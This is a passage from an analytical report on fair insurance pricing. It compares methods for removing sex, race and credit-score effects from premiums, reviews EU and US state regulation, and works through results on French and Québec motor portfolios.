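The result depends heavily on the causal assumptions. Suppose the health insurer assumes that being a man adds ten years to a person's "relative age". The male counterpart of a 30-year-old woman is then 40, and the formula charges both (50 + 30)/2 = 40, which is the transformed-age price. If sex has no effect on age, her counterpart is a 30-year-old man, and any price that ignores sex is counterfactually fair, including the unawareness price of 41.9. The second assumption is obviously right for age, but an insurer would find it much harder to choose for mileage or occupation.

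Generali Lince and colleagues first compared their method with the ordinary barycentre on simulated data, in which the recorded factor rose with the hidden characteristic in one group and fell with it in the other. The ordinary barycentre matched high values with high values and achieved overall parity, but it left a quarter of the original counterfactual gap. The new method removed the gap, but its error was about 18% higher. On the grades of more than 21,000 American law students, with race as the protected attribute, the new method left 0.9% of the gap and the ordinary barycentre left 8.8%, with almost the same accuracy. When they estimated the hidden characteristic with a neural network instead, their method left 20% of the gap. They prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

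Boonen and colleagues pursue the same goal without a hidden characteristic. They replace each customer's claim with the average of the actual claim and a weighted average of claims by similar customers of the other sex, then train the pricing model on the result. Of the methods they compared, this kept the estimated effect of sex on individual premiums most tightly around zero. It was also noticeably less accurate, and it did worse than the unawareness price at equalising the average premiums of women and men. They acknowledge that the approach is hard to validate, because researchers who use such weighted averages to study a change such as a new law can check them against data from before the change, and there is no such earlier period for a customer's sex.

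## Whether the insurer may know and use the attribute

An insurer needs some data on sex or ethnicity to correct its prices for them. It may use the protected attribute D to audit finished prices, to train a model, or to calculate one customer's quote. An auditor can work from a sample, which a third party can hold. Basing a quote on sex goes further, because every applicant has to state their sex and pays a price that depends on it.

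### Auditing, training and quoting

To audit for demographic parity, an auditor needs the premiums and group memberships of a sample of customers, whatever method produced the prices. To audit for proxy discrimination, the auditor also needs their claims to estimate μ(x, d).

| Price | Needs D for training | Needs D for each quote |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | No | No |
| Discrimination-free | Yes | No |
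| Adversarial training, balanced trees | Yes | No |
| Barycentre | Yes | Yes |
| Residuals, transformed rating factors | Yes | Yes |

The barycentre method needs the customer's sex to find their rank, and the transformed-factor method needs it to choose the right shift. Adversarial training can use data from past customers, so future customers don't have to disclose their sex.

### What the law restricts

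European Union law restricts insurers' use of a customer's sex mainly in the premiums they quote. Under Article 5(1) of Council Directive 2004/113/EC, the use of sex in calculating premiums "shall not result in differences in individuals' premiums and benefits". Article 5(3) applies the same rule to the costs of pregnancy and maternity, which are why women aged 20 to 40 cost more in the health portfolio. Article 5(2) originally let member states permit differences where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the Belgian law that used this exemption. In March 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that an exemption with no end date was incompatible with the directive's aim of equal treatment, and it invalidated the exemption from 21 December 2012. Since then, even an accurate estimate of the difference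 in risk between the sexes can't affect an individual's premium.

The rule concerns the resulting premium, not the data. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, published in the Official Journal in January 2012, let insurers keep collecting data on sex and using them for reserves, internal pricing, reinsurance and marketing. Estimating μ(x, d) and averaging over the sexes therefore seems compatible with the directive, as does training against an adversary, because women and men with the same rating factors pay the same premium. Ethnicity is harder to use because the General Data Protection Regulation treats ethnic origin, unlike sex, as a special category of data, which companies may process only under narrow exceptions.

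The directive applies the usual test of indirect discrimination to proxies, so a neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The Commission allows true risk factors, such as engine size, but this allowance applies to one factor at a time, so it can miss proxy discrimination. Age is a true risk factor in the health portfolio, yet 6.9 of the 30-year-old's unawareness price comes from inferring sex from age. Neither the directive nor the guidelines require the sexes to have the same distribution of premiums.

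In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Many of them bar insurers from intentionally using proxies for protected classes, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. An unawareness price would usually fall outside such a ban, because the other variables can act as proxies for the protected attribute without anyone intending it.

Colorado went further in 2021 with the bill SB 21-169, now a section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021). It covers data such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, and the algorithms that use them. Using them is unfair discrimination if

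- they correlate with a protected characteristic,
- the result is a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and
- the outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

The definition concerns outcomes regardless of intent, but it allows premium gaps that match losses. If one group's losses average 200 and another's average 300, average premiums of 200 and 300 would probably meet the definition but fail demographic parity. A parity price would charge both groups 250 on average, and customers in the lower-loss group might argue that their premiums exceed what their losses justify.

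The statute names nine characteristics, but the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which implements it, covers only race. Since October 2025 the regulation has applied to private car and health insurers as well as life insurers. They must keep an inventory of their external data and models, put a board or board committee in charge of the framework, and remedy any unfair discrimination that the Division's quantitative tests detect. The Division hasn't yet adopted those tests. Until it does, a bulletin it reissued on 10 June 2026 excuses insurers from describing any testing in their annual reports, as the compliance firm ResourcePro explains in *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

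A draft from September 2023 shows what such tests might look like. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a life insurer would test its premiums as follows:

1. Estimate each customer's race from their name and address.
2. Regress the premium per $1,000 of cover on estimated race, with optional controls for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
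3. Stop if the difference from white customers is not statistically significant or is below 5% of the average premium.
4. Otherwise regress the premium on all the rating variables, first without estimated race and then with it.
5. Treat any external variable whose coefficient changes as unfairly discriminatory.

Steps 2 and 3 test a weak version of conditional parity, since they compare only averages among customers with the same values of the controls. A small insurer could pass because it has too few customers for a difference to be statistically significant. Gender is an ordinary control here, even though it can't affect an individual's premium in the EU.

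Steps 4 and 5 are meant to detect proxies, but both regressions predict the premium, which the insurer calculates from the rating variables. If the tariff is linear, these variables reproduce the premium exactly, so adding race changes no coefficient, however much a credit score's weight in the tariff reflects race. If the tariff isn't linear, adding race would shift nearly every coefficient a little, and the draft doesn't specify how small a shift to ignore. A proxy effect would show up if the insurer regressed claims on the same variables.

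New York's regulator published Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. According to the law firm Locke Lord, it applies to all insurers authorised to write business in the state. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2024), describes the assessment the letter calls for as a mandatory three-step process. The insurer first checks whether its external data or AI system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected class. If so, it needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If it has one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. Fair-pricing methods are most likely to matter in this last step, because a discrimination-free or adversarially trained price might be such an alternative. An insurer that finds no alternative can keep a gap it has justified.

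The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC-25* (February 2024) applies the state's existing law on unfair discrimination to decisions that insurers make with AI. In December 2026, Connecticut proposed that insurers continuously test the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have mechanisms to halt unauthorised actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Testing could produce evidence about outcomes, but requiring it would not by itself limit the gap between groups. None of these rules, in Europe or the United States, requires demographic parity.

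### When the correction is itself discrimination

Under the barycentre, a man of 45 pays 4.5 more than a woman of the same age. The distribution of premiums is the same for both sexes, but the directive protects him as an individual, so closing a gap between groups is no defence under Article 5(1). Using transformed ages also breaches the directive, because women and men of the same age pay different amounts. European insurers therefore can't use either method to set individual premiums for parity between the sexes, although they can use the results as a benchmark.

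Article 6 of the directive makes an exception for positive action, letting member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to sex. It addresses governments, so an insurer probably couldn't rely on it to justify its own tariff.

Accuracy is one good argument for letting the insurer use D when it quotes a premium. In the health portfolio, the barycentre has a much smaller error than any price calculated from age alone.

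Another argument is that leaving out sex doesn't stop a model from estimating it. Chzhen and Schreuder, and Divol and Gaucher, found that the most accurate parity rules without D rely on such estimates, and that the people who lose are those who resemble the other group. A man of 30 in the health portfolio, whose expected claim is 20, pays no more than about 30 under the barycentre. Under the price based on distance from age 40, which doesn't use his sex, he pays 42.3, largely because most customers of his age are women.

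The case against using the attribute begins with the same man at 45. He did nothing to create the gap between women and men, yet the correction charges him more than a woman who costs the insurer 10 more than he does. This is hard to explain to him without talking about other people. The price also depends on what he writes on the form, so he could save 4.5 by claiming to be a woman. For ethnicity, an insurer could hardly check the answer, and many people belong to more than one group. Once every quote includes a field for ethnicity, an insurer could also use it to charge some groups more.

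Most of these objections are much weaker when the insurer uses D only in audits and training, since nobody's price then depends on their own answer. The main remaining concern is privacy. A ban on collecting the data also makes proxies harder to detect. For example, nobody can tell whether postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity in British car insurance, because the insurers hold no data on ethnicity. The law on quotes has a clear purpose, but restrictions on audits mostly protect insurers from finding out whether their prices rely on such proxies.

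### Parity without the attribute at the quote

An insurer can reach exact parity without asking customers for D if it knows the probability of each group given the rating factors. Take everyone who pays a certain amount. The share of women among them is the average of P(woman | X) over those people. Parity requires this share to equal the share of women in the portfolio, so a price π(X) satisfies parity if and only if

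E[ P(D = d | X) | π(X) ] = P(D = d) for every group d.

The price based on distance from age 40 meets this condition in the health portfolio. It pools 30-year-olds, of whom 73.1% are women, with an equal number of 50-year-olds, of whom 26.9% are women. Simon and colleagues' balanced trees apply this condition directly to the customers in each final group.

The insurer then has to decide which customers to pool. The most accurate price for a pool is its average expected claim, so pooling increases the error by the variation in the unawareness price within each pool. No price calculated from age alone can have an error below 197.2, the error of the unawareness price. The better of the two age-only parity prices described earlier has an error of about 220, against about 144 for the barycentre. About 53 of this difference comes from not using sex, and the other 23 from pooling ages whose expected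 claims differ.

Parity is now only as exact as the estimate of P(D | X). If 78% of the 30-year-olds are really women and the share of women among 50-year-olds is as estimated, more than half of the people at the shared price are women. An insurer can't detect this from its quotes, because they don't include D, so it needs a fresh sample that does.

A different compromise is the averaged barycentre price from the Québec study. Côté, Côté and Charpentier call it the "hyperaware" premium in *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates*, and define it as the most accurate approximation of the parity price that doesn't directly use the protected attribute. If π(x, d) is the barycentre price, the hyperaware premium is

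h(x) = Σ_d π(x, d) · P(D = d | X = x)

The weights are the same ones that cause proxy discrimination in the unawareness price. For a 45-year-old in the health portfolio, the premium is 0.378 × 37.5 + 0.622 × 42.0 = 40.3. Other ages work out as follows:

| Age | Barycentre, woman | Barycentre, man | Hyperaware | Discrimination-free | Unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 30.0 | 39.5 |
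| 35 | 49.0 | 33.5 | 43.1 | 40.0 | 43.7 |
| 45 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| 55 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| 65 | 65.0 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.8 |

By numerical integration, the hyperaware premium has a mean squared error of about 206, only 9 above that of the unawareness price. But women pay 38.5 on average and men pay 44.0, a gap of 5.5, compared with 3.2 under the unawareness price. So in this portfolio the hyperaware premium, which approximates a parity price, is further from parity than a price with no correction. This happens because the barycentre achieves parity by charging women and men of the same age different amounts, and the averaging removes that difference.

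The hyperaware premium satisfies parity at two extremes. If the rating factors reveal everyone's group, all the weight falls on the person's own group, which gives the barycentre price. If the factors reveal nothing about the group, any price calculated from them satisfies parity. Real portfolios lie between these extremes, where the premium may not satisfy parity. It stays as close as possible to each person's barycentre price, which is a reasonable aim, but an insurer that needs parity should pool customers instead.

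### Missing, randomised and inferred attributes

Many insurers know the attribute for only some customers. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* trains one neural network to estimate both the best-estimate price for each group and the probability of each group, which together give the unawareness price. Customers whose sex is known help to train both parts, and the claims of customers whose sex is missing help to train the combined price. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one with full data, and clearly more accurate when part of the data was missing. Neither network can fully correct for customers who decline to answer for reasons related to their claims, because those who do answer then aren't representative.

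Customers may be more willing to answer if nobody can be sure that their answer is true. In randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, each person gives their real answer with a known probability and a false one otherwise. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) uses such data to estimate the discrimination-free price. The insurer never receives anyone's true attribute. It sends claims and transformed rating factors to a trusted third party, which holds the randomised attributes, trains the model and returns the prices.

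Using the randomised answers as if they were true would undo most of the correction. Suppose a quarter of customers in the health portfolio, chosen at random, are recorded as the other sex. Among 30-year-olds, the average claim is then 46.7 for recorded women and 34.3 for recorded men, instead of 50 and 20. Averaging these gives a price of 40.5, compared with a true discrimination-free price of 35 and an unawareness price of 41.9.

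If the insurer knows that a quarter of the records are wrong, it can recover the true figures. It has two equations for total claims, one for recorded women and one for recorded men, and two unknowns, the total claims of actual women and of actual men. The solution is again 50 and 20. Errors at this rate halve the apparent difference between the groups. Doubling the difference to correct for this also doubles the sampling error, so the insurer needs about four times as much data for the same precision. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a known error rate and for one that has to be estimated, but their results concern the discrimination-free price and don't extend to parity.

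The effect of random errors in D on parity depends on whether the quote uses D. If the price depends only on the rating factors, random errors shrink the measured gap but don't eliminate it. For example, if the groups are the same size and a quarter of each sex is misrecorded, the measured difference in distribution functions is half the true one at every price. A measured gap of zero therefore means a true gap of zero, so adversarial training can still aim for parity, although the adversary has a weaker signal to learn from.

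A price that uses the recorded attribute has no such protection. Suppose half of a portfolio are women with fitted prices of about 100 and half are men with fitted prices of about 200, and a quarter of each sex is recorded as the other. The insurer applies the barycentre to the recorded groups. In both of them, a quarter of people now pay about 100, half pay about 150 and a quarter pay about 200, which is exact parity. The actual groups look different:

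| Price | Actual women | Actual men |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 0% | 50% |

Women pay 125 on average and men pay 175. The correction closed only half of the original gap, and an auditor using the same records would find nothing wrong.

If the two groups are equally large in the records and in reality, and a share δ of each recorded group is misrecorded, exact parity between the recorded groups still allows a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of up to 2δ between the actual groups. The example reaches this limit, with a gap of 0.5. If 10% of records are wrong, the limit is 0.2, about the same as the gap under the unawareness price in the health portfolio. The finite-sample guarantee for post-processing also applies only to the groups as the insurer records them.

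Inferring race is riskier than randomising it, because the errors aren't random. Colorado's statute doesn't require insurers to collect data on race, so they need a way to infer it to run the tests. The method in the state's draft, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, combines how common a person's names are in each racial group with the racial mix of the area where they live. The draft has four categories (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white), with none for Native Americans or people of more than one race.

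The address also affects the premium in many kinds of insurance, so errors in inferred race can be correlated with price. Suppose two areas have the same number of customers. In one, 80% of customers belong to a minority and everyone pays 700. In the other, 10% do and everyone pays 500. The true averages are about 678 for minority customers and 536 for white customers, a gap of 141. An auditor who ignores names and assigns each customer to the larger group in their area finds averages of 700 and 500, a gap of 200.

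Using the probabilities avoids this error. If each customer in the first area counts as 80% minority and 20% white, and customers in the second area are weighted by their own probabilities, the gap comes out at 141 again. But the estimate is accurate only if race is unrelated to price among people with the same names and address. Suppose white customers' prices stay the same but minority customers pay 50 more, for example because of lower credit scores. The true gap is then about 191, but the auditor finds about 166 and misses half of the extra 50. The method can therefore overstate or understate a disparity, and the insurer can't tell which without true data on race for at least some customers.

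## What parity costs on real insurance data

Because insurers' records rarely include ethnicity, researchers have mostly compared pricing methods on motor policies that record the driver's sex. Few such comparisons exist, and Israni, Daly and colleagues, who test conventional insurance models against machine learning, note that thorough studies of both accuracy and fairness are scarce.

### Seven prices on one French portfolio

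Boonen and colleagues ran the widest comparison, on two French motor portfolios of 100,000 and 17,001 policies, with sex as the protected attribute. They fitted most of the methods twice, once with a generalised linear model (GLM), the traditional regression for insurance tariffs, and once with XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees.

The table gives the XGBoost results for the larger portfolio. The first column of figures is the root mean squared error. The second compares the average premiums of women and men, and 1 means they are equal. The third is the sensitivity measure described earlier, which is lower when similar customers pay similar prices. The last is the median estimated effect of sex on a customer's premium.

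| Price | Root mean squared error | Ratio of averages | Sensitivity | Effect of sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 459.1 | 0.74 | 1,398 | −20.0 |
| Unawareness | 462.4 | 0.89 | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| Residuals | 465.8 | 0.95 | 1,391 | −6.2 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.3 | 0.88 | 1,363 | 1.3 |
| Barycentre | 461.3 | 0.89 | 1,368 | 4.8 |
| Synthetic control | 462.9 | 0.89 | 1,316 | 0.1 |
| Chosen compromise | 462.7 | 0.94 | 1,272 | −1.0 |

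The best estimate is the most accurate price and has the widest gap between the sexes, with men paying more. When Boonen and colleagues removed sex from the model, the gap reversed and women paid more on average, so the 0.89 in the table is presumably men's average premium divided by women's.

Using residuals brought the sexes' average premiums closest together but was the least accurate method. The averages were even closer with the GLM, which fits the earlier result that residuals guarantee equal averages only for linear prices. Boonen and colleagues infer that the original gap came mainly from discrimination rather than real differences in risk. That doesn't follow, because subtracting each sex's average from every rating factor closes the gap whatever caused it.

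The synthetic-control method did best of the single methods on the last two columns. It blends each customer's claim with those of similar customers of the other sex.

Two of the figures conflict with theory. The barycentre should give both sexes the same distribution of premiums, and so a ratio very close to 1, but the ratio in the table is 0.89. Boonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on proxies, which the method doesn't change. That reliance shouldn't matter, because matching by rank gives parity with any fitted model. A more likely cause is a difference in implementation, such as correcting the number and size of claims separately.

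The other conflict concerns accuracy. No price that ignores sex can have a smaller expected squared error than the true unawareness price, yet the discrimination-free price had an error 1.1 lower than the estimated unawareness price. This difference, about a sixth of the column's range, must come from estimation error or chance.

### Searching for a compromise among four aims

No method did best on all four measures, so Boonen and colleagues looked for a price that did reasonably well on each. They trained a small neural network to combine the residual and synthetic-control prices, with weights that can differ from customer to customer.

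The search imitates evolution, starting with 50 random versions of the network and scoring each on the four aims. It favours versions for which no other is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. It then recombines and randomly alters the selected versions, and repeats this for 25 rounds. The result is a set of trade-offs, and the user has to choose among them.

With XGBoost, the models the search kept included one that charged everyone the same premium. A flat premium scores perfectly on all three fairness measures, so such a search can always keep it, however inaccurate it is.

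To choose one version, Boonen and colleagues defined a hypothetical ideal price with the best score on every aim and a hypothetical worst price with the poorest. They picked the version that was relatively close to the ideal and far from the worst, weighting accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness at 0.3 each and counterfactual fairness at 0.1.

These weights are less balanced than they look. The selection rule divides each measure by the square root of the sum of its squares, so a measure that varies little between candidates has little effect on the choice. Among the seven prices in the table, the root mean squared error varies by 1.5%, while the ratio's distance from 1 varies almost fivefold. Going from worst to best therefore changes a price's position about 100 times as much for group fairness as for accuracy, although both have a weight of 0.3. The candidates in the search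 probably varied more in accuracy, since some were nearly flat, but a regulator who set the weights would still not know how much each aim counted.

The chosen compromise was better than the unawareness price on all three fairness measures, and its root mean squared error was only 0.3 higher. It was more accurate than either of the prices it combines. Calculating residuals requires each new customer's sex, although Boonen and colleagues say that the compromise prices customers without knowing it. European Union law would therefore rule out the compromise for individual premiums.

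### Matching prices to rules

Xin and Huang used the same 100,000 French policies, from 2009 and 2010, and asked which price would satisfy which kind of regulation.

| Rule | Level of fairness | Matching price |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Neither | Best estimate |
| Ban on the protected attribute | Individual | Unawareness or discrimination-free |
| Ban on a particular proxy | Individual | Unawareness without that factor |
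| Disparate impact standard | Group | Some or all rating factors transformed |
| Community rating | Group | Some or all rating factors transformed |
| Affirmative action | Neither | None |

The disparate impact standard comes from American employment and housing law and restricts neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group. Community rating charges everyone on the same plan the same premium. Transformed factors would do the same only if every characteristic were protected.

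The rules can also conflict, because an insurer that transformed its factors to meet the group standard would break a ban on using sex. Xin and Huang didn't test adversaries or balanced trees, which could satisfy both rules.

They report average premiums for each sex. To see what effect a richer dataset might have, they also created a proxy for sex from ten yes-or-no variables, each with a 60% chance of matching the policyholder's sex. Together, these variables can predict sex correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing "man". The table shows the XGBoost averages.

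| Price | Men | Women | Men, with proxy | Women, with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 131.1 | 94.5 | – | – |
| Unawareness | 114.4 | 123.4 | 118.5 | 116.4 |
| All factors transformed | 117.7 | 117.6 | 120.6 | 112.6 |
| Discrimination-free | 114.2 | 123.7 | – | – |

Men cost more to insure than women at every age in these data, but the women are younger on average and young drivers cost more. As a result, women pay 8% more than men when the model omits sex. Boonen and colleagues, using the same portfolio, instead attribute women's higher premiums to many older women. The two explanations conflict, and Xin and Huang's, that the women are younger, is better supported because their transformation raised women's ages and lowered men's.

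Adding the proxy to the unawareness price shrank the gap between the averages from 9.0 to 2.1. The proxy let the model charge men more because of their sex, which offset the effect of women's younger ages. An auditor who looked only at averages would conclude that the insurer had improved, even though the price now relied more on guessing the customer's sex.

Transforming the factors almost closed the gap in the original data but left a gap of 8.0 when the proxy was present. The GLM gave nearly the same result. The method failed where an insurer would most need it, although the reason isn't clear from the averages alone.

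Xin and Huang also tried transforming only some factors. Adjusting age, or an insurance score that includes age, made the price both fairer and more accurate than the unawareness price. Accuracy could improve because the transformation uses sex, which the unawareness price leaves out. Treating women as older and men as younger lowers women's premiums and raises men's, which moves both towards their actual costs. Adjusting population density made the price less accurate.

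The corrected prices and the unawareness price all had a ratio of averages between 0.8 and 1.2, so Xin and Huang suggest choosing among them by accuracy. That range is wide enough for an insurer to pass just by deleting sex, which means the test can't distinguish an insurer that aimed for parity from one that didn't.

Both teams also looked for signs of adverse selection. For each customer, they divided a rival's uncorrected price by the corrected price. Customers with a high ratio would save money by joining the insurer, and those with a low ratio would save by leaving. They then compared the two groups' actual claims. Xin and Huang found that an insurer using corrected prices would mostly gain low-risk customers and lose high-risk ones. Boonen and colleagues found the same with GLMs but the opposite with XGBoost.

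The choice of rival may explain the disagreement. Xin and Huang always compared with a GLM, so their XGBoost prices had an accuracy advantage unrelated to fairness, whereas Boonen and colleagues compared XGBoost with XGBoost. Neither team observed real customers switching.

### Comparing whole distributions

In *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates*, Côté, Côté and Charpentier used the roughly 768,000 Québec vehicles described earlier, with a low credit score as the protected attribute. They fitted one price from each of their five families, using boosted trees and 16 rating factors, and compared the price distributions of customers with low and high scores. They also included an insurer's actual tariff, altered for confidentiality.

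| Price | Gap in claims per dollar of premium | Gap in proxy effects | Gap in premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.04 | $67 | $117 |
| Altered tariff | 0.18 | $36 | $86 |
| Unawareness | 0.28 | $13 | $63 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.34 | $0 | $50 |
| Hyperaware | 0.39 | $10 | $50 |
| Barycentre | 0.60 | $50 | $0.9 |

Each figure is a Wasserstein distance between the two groups. In the middle column, any departure from the discrimination-free price counts as a proxy effect, so that price scores zero by definition.

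The barycentre nearly eliminated the gap in premiums, as theory predicts, which makes the 0.89 in Boonen and colleagues' comparison look even more like an implementation error. In the first column, each group's claims are about the same share of its premiums under the best estimate. Under the barycentre, the shares differ by about 60 cents per dollar, because customers with low credit scores pay much less than they cost and the others pay more. The order of the rows is nearly the same in both columns, so in this portfolio the methods that made premiums more equal generally made value for money less equal.

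Deleting the credit score cut the gap in premiums by almost half, from $117 to $63. The unawareness price did not recover the rest of the difference even with all 16 factors, so the rating factors only partly substitute for the score.

Côté and colleagues also found that the highest and lowest of the five prices differed by $55 for the average customer, on an average premium of $191. The difference was $161 for inexperienced drivers without property insurance, the segment with the largest proxy effects. Under the barycentre, most customers with high scores paid modest surcharges, which funded much larger discounts for the smaller group with low scores.

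Full distributions are also available for the French portfolio that Boonen and colleagues used. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), Lee, Antonio and colleagues protected sex and region together, giving 20 groups. They trained a neural network to predict the number of claims and left both attributes out of its inputs. Instead of an adversary, they added a penalty based on distance covariance, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent.

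On the fifth of policies held out for testing, the better version cut the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each group's distribution is from the overall one, from 0.0282 to 0.0018. Poisson deviance, a standard measure of error for claim counts, rose by 0.8%, from 0.5450 to 0.5494.

In their validation data, a weak penalty removed 73% of the divergence and raised their main error measure by 0.4%. A penalty 15 times as strong removed nearly all of the rest and raised the error by a further 2%. An insurer that accepts approximate parity could therefore avoid most of the added error. The result also depends on treating region as a protected attribute, which suppresses real regional differences in risk, as in Grari and colleagues' test with longitude and latitude.

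### What the comparisons can support

Most of the error in predicting insurance claims is chance, which no model can remove, so a rise of 0.8% in the error may not be negligible. Suppose a flat premium has an error of 100 and a good model has 97. A correction that raises the model's error to 98 increases it by only 1% but removes a third of the model's advantage over the flat premium. Simon and colleagues reported the loss in their Belgian results as a share of this advantage, which is why their parity forest appears to lose far more accuracy (16%) than the corrected models in the French comparisons.

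In the French data, noise can easily hide the accuracy lost to parity. Xin and Huang put expected claims at 131 for men and 94.5 for women, and their averages imply that about 63% of the policyholders are men. Charging men and women the same average price must therefore add at least 0.63 × 0.37 × 36.6², or about 310, to the mean squared error. Boonen and colleagues' best estimate has a mean squared error of about 211,000, so the extra 310 would raise the root mean squared error from 459.1 to 459.4.

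The prices in the table differ by up to 6.7, so much of the variation probably reflects how well each model happened to fit. With 20,000 test policies, the standard error on the 310 would be about 115. An insurer could probably detect the cost of parity but would struggle to tell which of two similar corrections was cheaper.

An addition of 310 still matters to customers. Its square root is about 18, so the typical premium has to move by at least 18, or 15% of the average. The same calculation for credit scores in Québec gives about $57, or 30% of the average premium. How much parity changes premiums depends on how far apart the groups are, so results for sex in French motor insurance are a poor guide to attributes with larger gaps.

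Huang and Hooker report that Illinois car insurers' quotes were 35.5% higher on average in zip codes with a non-white majority, before any adjustment for risk. But only 104 of the 923 zip codes have a non-white majority, and the data contain no records of individual customers or claims, so researchers can't use them to compare the pricing methods. *B-Fair* (2026), which applies a test of individual fairness to the same quotes, has the same limitation.

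Boonen and colleagues, Xin and Huang, and Lee and colleagues all used the same 100,000 policies, and Grari and colleagues appear to have used them too in the adversarial experiments described earlier. Agreement between these four studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across data from four separate insurers would be. The policies also predate the 2012 ban on pricing by sex, and Xin and Huang used only six rating factors. A modern insurer's much richer data could predict a customer's sex more accurately, and the results with the invented proxy suggest that this could change both the amount of proxy discrimination and how well the corrections work.

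Boonen and colleagues and Xin and Huang measured group fairness only by averages, so their figures can't establish full parity. Even less has been published about effects on individuals. Charpentier and colleagues showed the barycentre's effect on a few example drivers, while the other two papers plotted average changes by age and sex. Only the Québec study shows how widely the prices differ for the same customer.

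All these portfolios contain only people who bought a policy. Hansen and colleagues point out that a regulator may care about everyone the tariff will apply to, and that this population can differ from the insurer's current customers in its mix of risks and protected groups. A price that satisfies parity in the portfolio may then fail it among the people who ask for quotes.

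## What happens to parity after the model is built

Most fair-pricing methods correct the pure premium, but customers pay a final price that includes expenses and profit and reflects discounts and renewal adjustments. Customers also join and leave, so this year's portfolio may differ from the one used for the correction. Some of these changes preserve parity and others undo it.

### From the pure premium to the bill

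In the post-processing example, the five parity prices were 260, 360, 440, 600 and 940, and a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men paid each one. If the insurer adds 10 for fixed expenses and divides the sum by 0.75 to cover commissions and profit, the bills are 360, 493, 600, 813 and 1,267, and a fifth of each sex still pays each amount. Any rule that depends only on the price preserves parity, including rounding and a minimum premium. If the rule is also increasing, people stay in the same order within their sex.

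Discounts usually depend on something else. Suppose half of each sex has a parity price of 300 and half has 500, and the insurer takes 10% off for customers who pay for the whole year in advance. If the women who do so are all in the 500 half and the men are all in the 300 half, the bills are

- 300 or 450 for women, an average of 375,
- 270 or 500 for men, an average of 385.

A discount can break parity in premiums even if exactly half of each sex gets it, and an audit of the discount alone would find nothing wrong. To keep parity, the insurer must give the discount to the same share of women as of men at each pre-discount price. It is safer to correct the final commercial premium, as *OptiGrad* does with its penalty.

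Limits on renewal increases can also break parity. Suppose the same insurer charged best-estimate premiums last year and now moves to parity prices, but promises that nobody's premium will rise by more than 10%.

| Rank in own group | Parity price | Woman, last year | Woman, this year | Man, last year | Man, this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 200 | 220 | 300 | 260 |
| 2 | 360 | 300 | 330 | 400 | 360 |
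| 3 | 440 | 350 | 385 | 500 | 440 |
| 4 | 600 | 450 | 495 | 700 | 600 |
| 5 | 940 | 700 | 770 | 1,100 | 940 |

Women now pay 440 on average and men 520. The insurer collects 488 per policy against expected claims of 520, because the men's reductions take effect at once while the women's increases are phased in. If nothing else changes, prices reach parity at the fourth renewal. The partial correction described earlier avoids this loss by changing men's prices as gradually as women's. Closing 29% of each person's gap in the first year keeps every increase within 10% and leaves total income unchanged. But women then pay about 435 on average and men about 577, which is much further from parity than under the cap.

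Insurers also want a margin against bad years. Hansen and colleagues measure a portfolio's coverage by its average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In their example, requiring the total effect on each protected group's premiums to stay exactly fixed left only one possible set of class premiums, so the insurer couldn't move premiums between classes to improve its coverage.

### Charging by willingness to pay

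Price optimisation is a more deliberate departure from the pure premium. The insurer estimates how a customer would react to a higher price (their price elasticity) and charges more to those who would probably accept it. The Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026) gives the example of charging long-term customers more on the assumption that they are less likely to shop around.

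The effect of price optimization on parity depends on who shops around. Suppose the insurer adds 10% to the renewals of customers it expects to stay, and these are 60% of the women and 30% of the men at every price level. Average premiums rise from 520 for both sexes to 551 for women and 536 for men, although the insurer never uses sex and its pure premiums satisfy parity exactly. The Consumer Federation of America argues in *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* that the practice raises premiums for people without the time or the choices to shop around, whatever their risk. If such people are more common in one protected group than in another, that group will pay more on average.

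Michigan banned price optimization in property and casualty ratemaking in 2026. Senator Jeremy Moss introduced the bill in June, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed it on 21 September (MichiganVotes, *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98*, 2026). The law took effect immediately (Santiago, *Michigan bans price optimization in property and casualty ratemaking*, 2026). The original bill covered behaviour such as shopping with other insurers, cancelling early or complaining to an agent, according to News From The States. The Insurance Alliance of Michigan, a trade group, supported a ban "in concept" but warned that the bill could also prohibit some discounts (Michigan Public, *Bill to ban basing insurance rates on consumer behavior heads to state House*, 2026).

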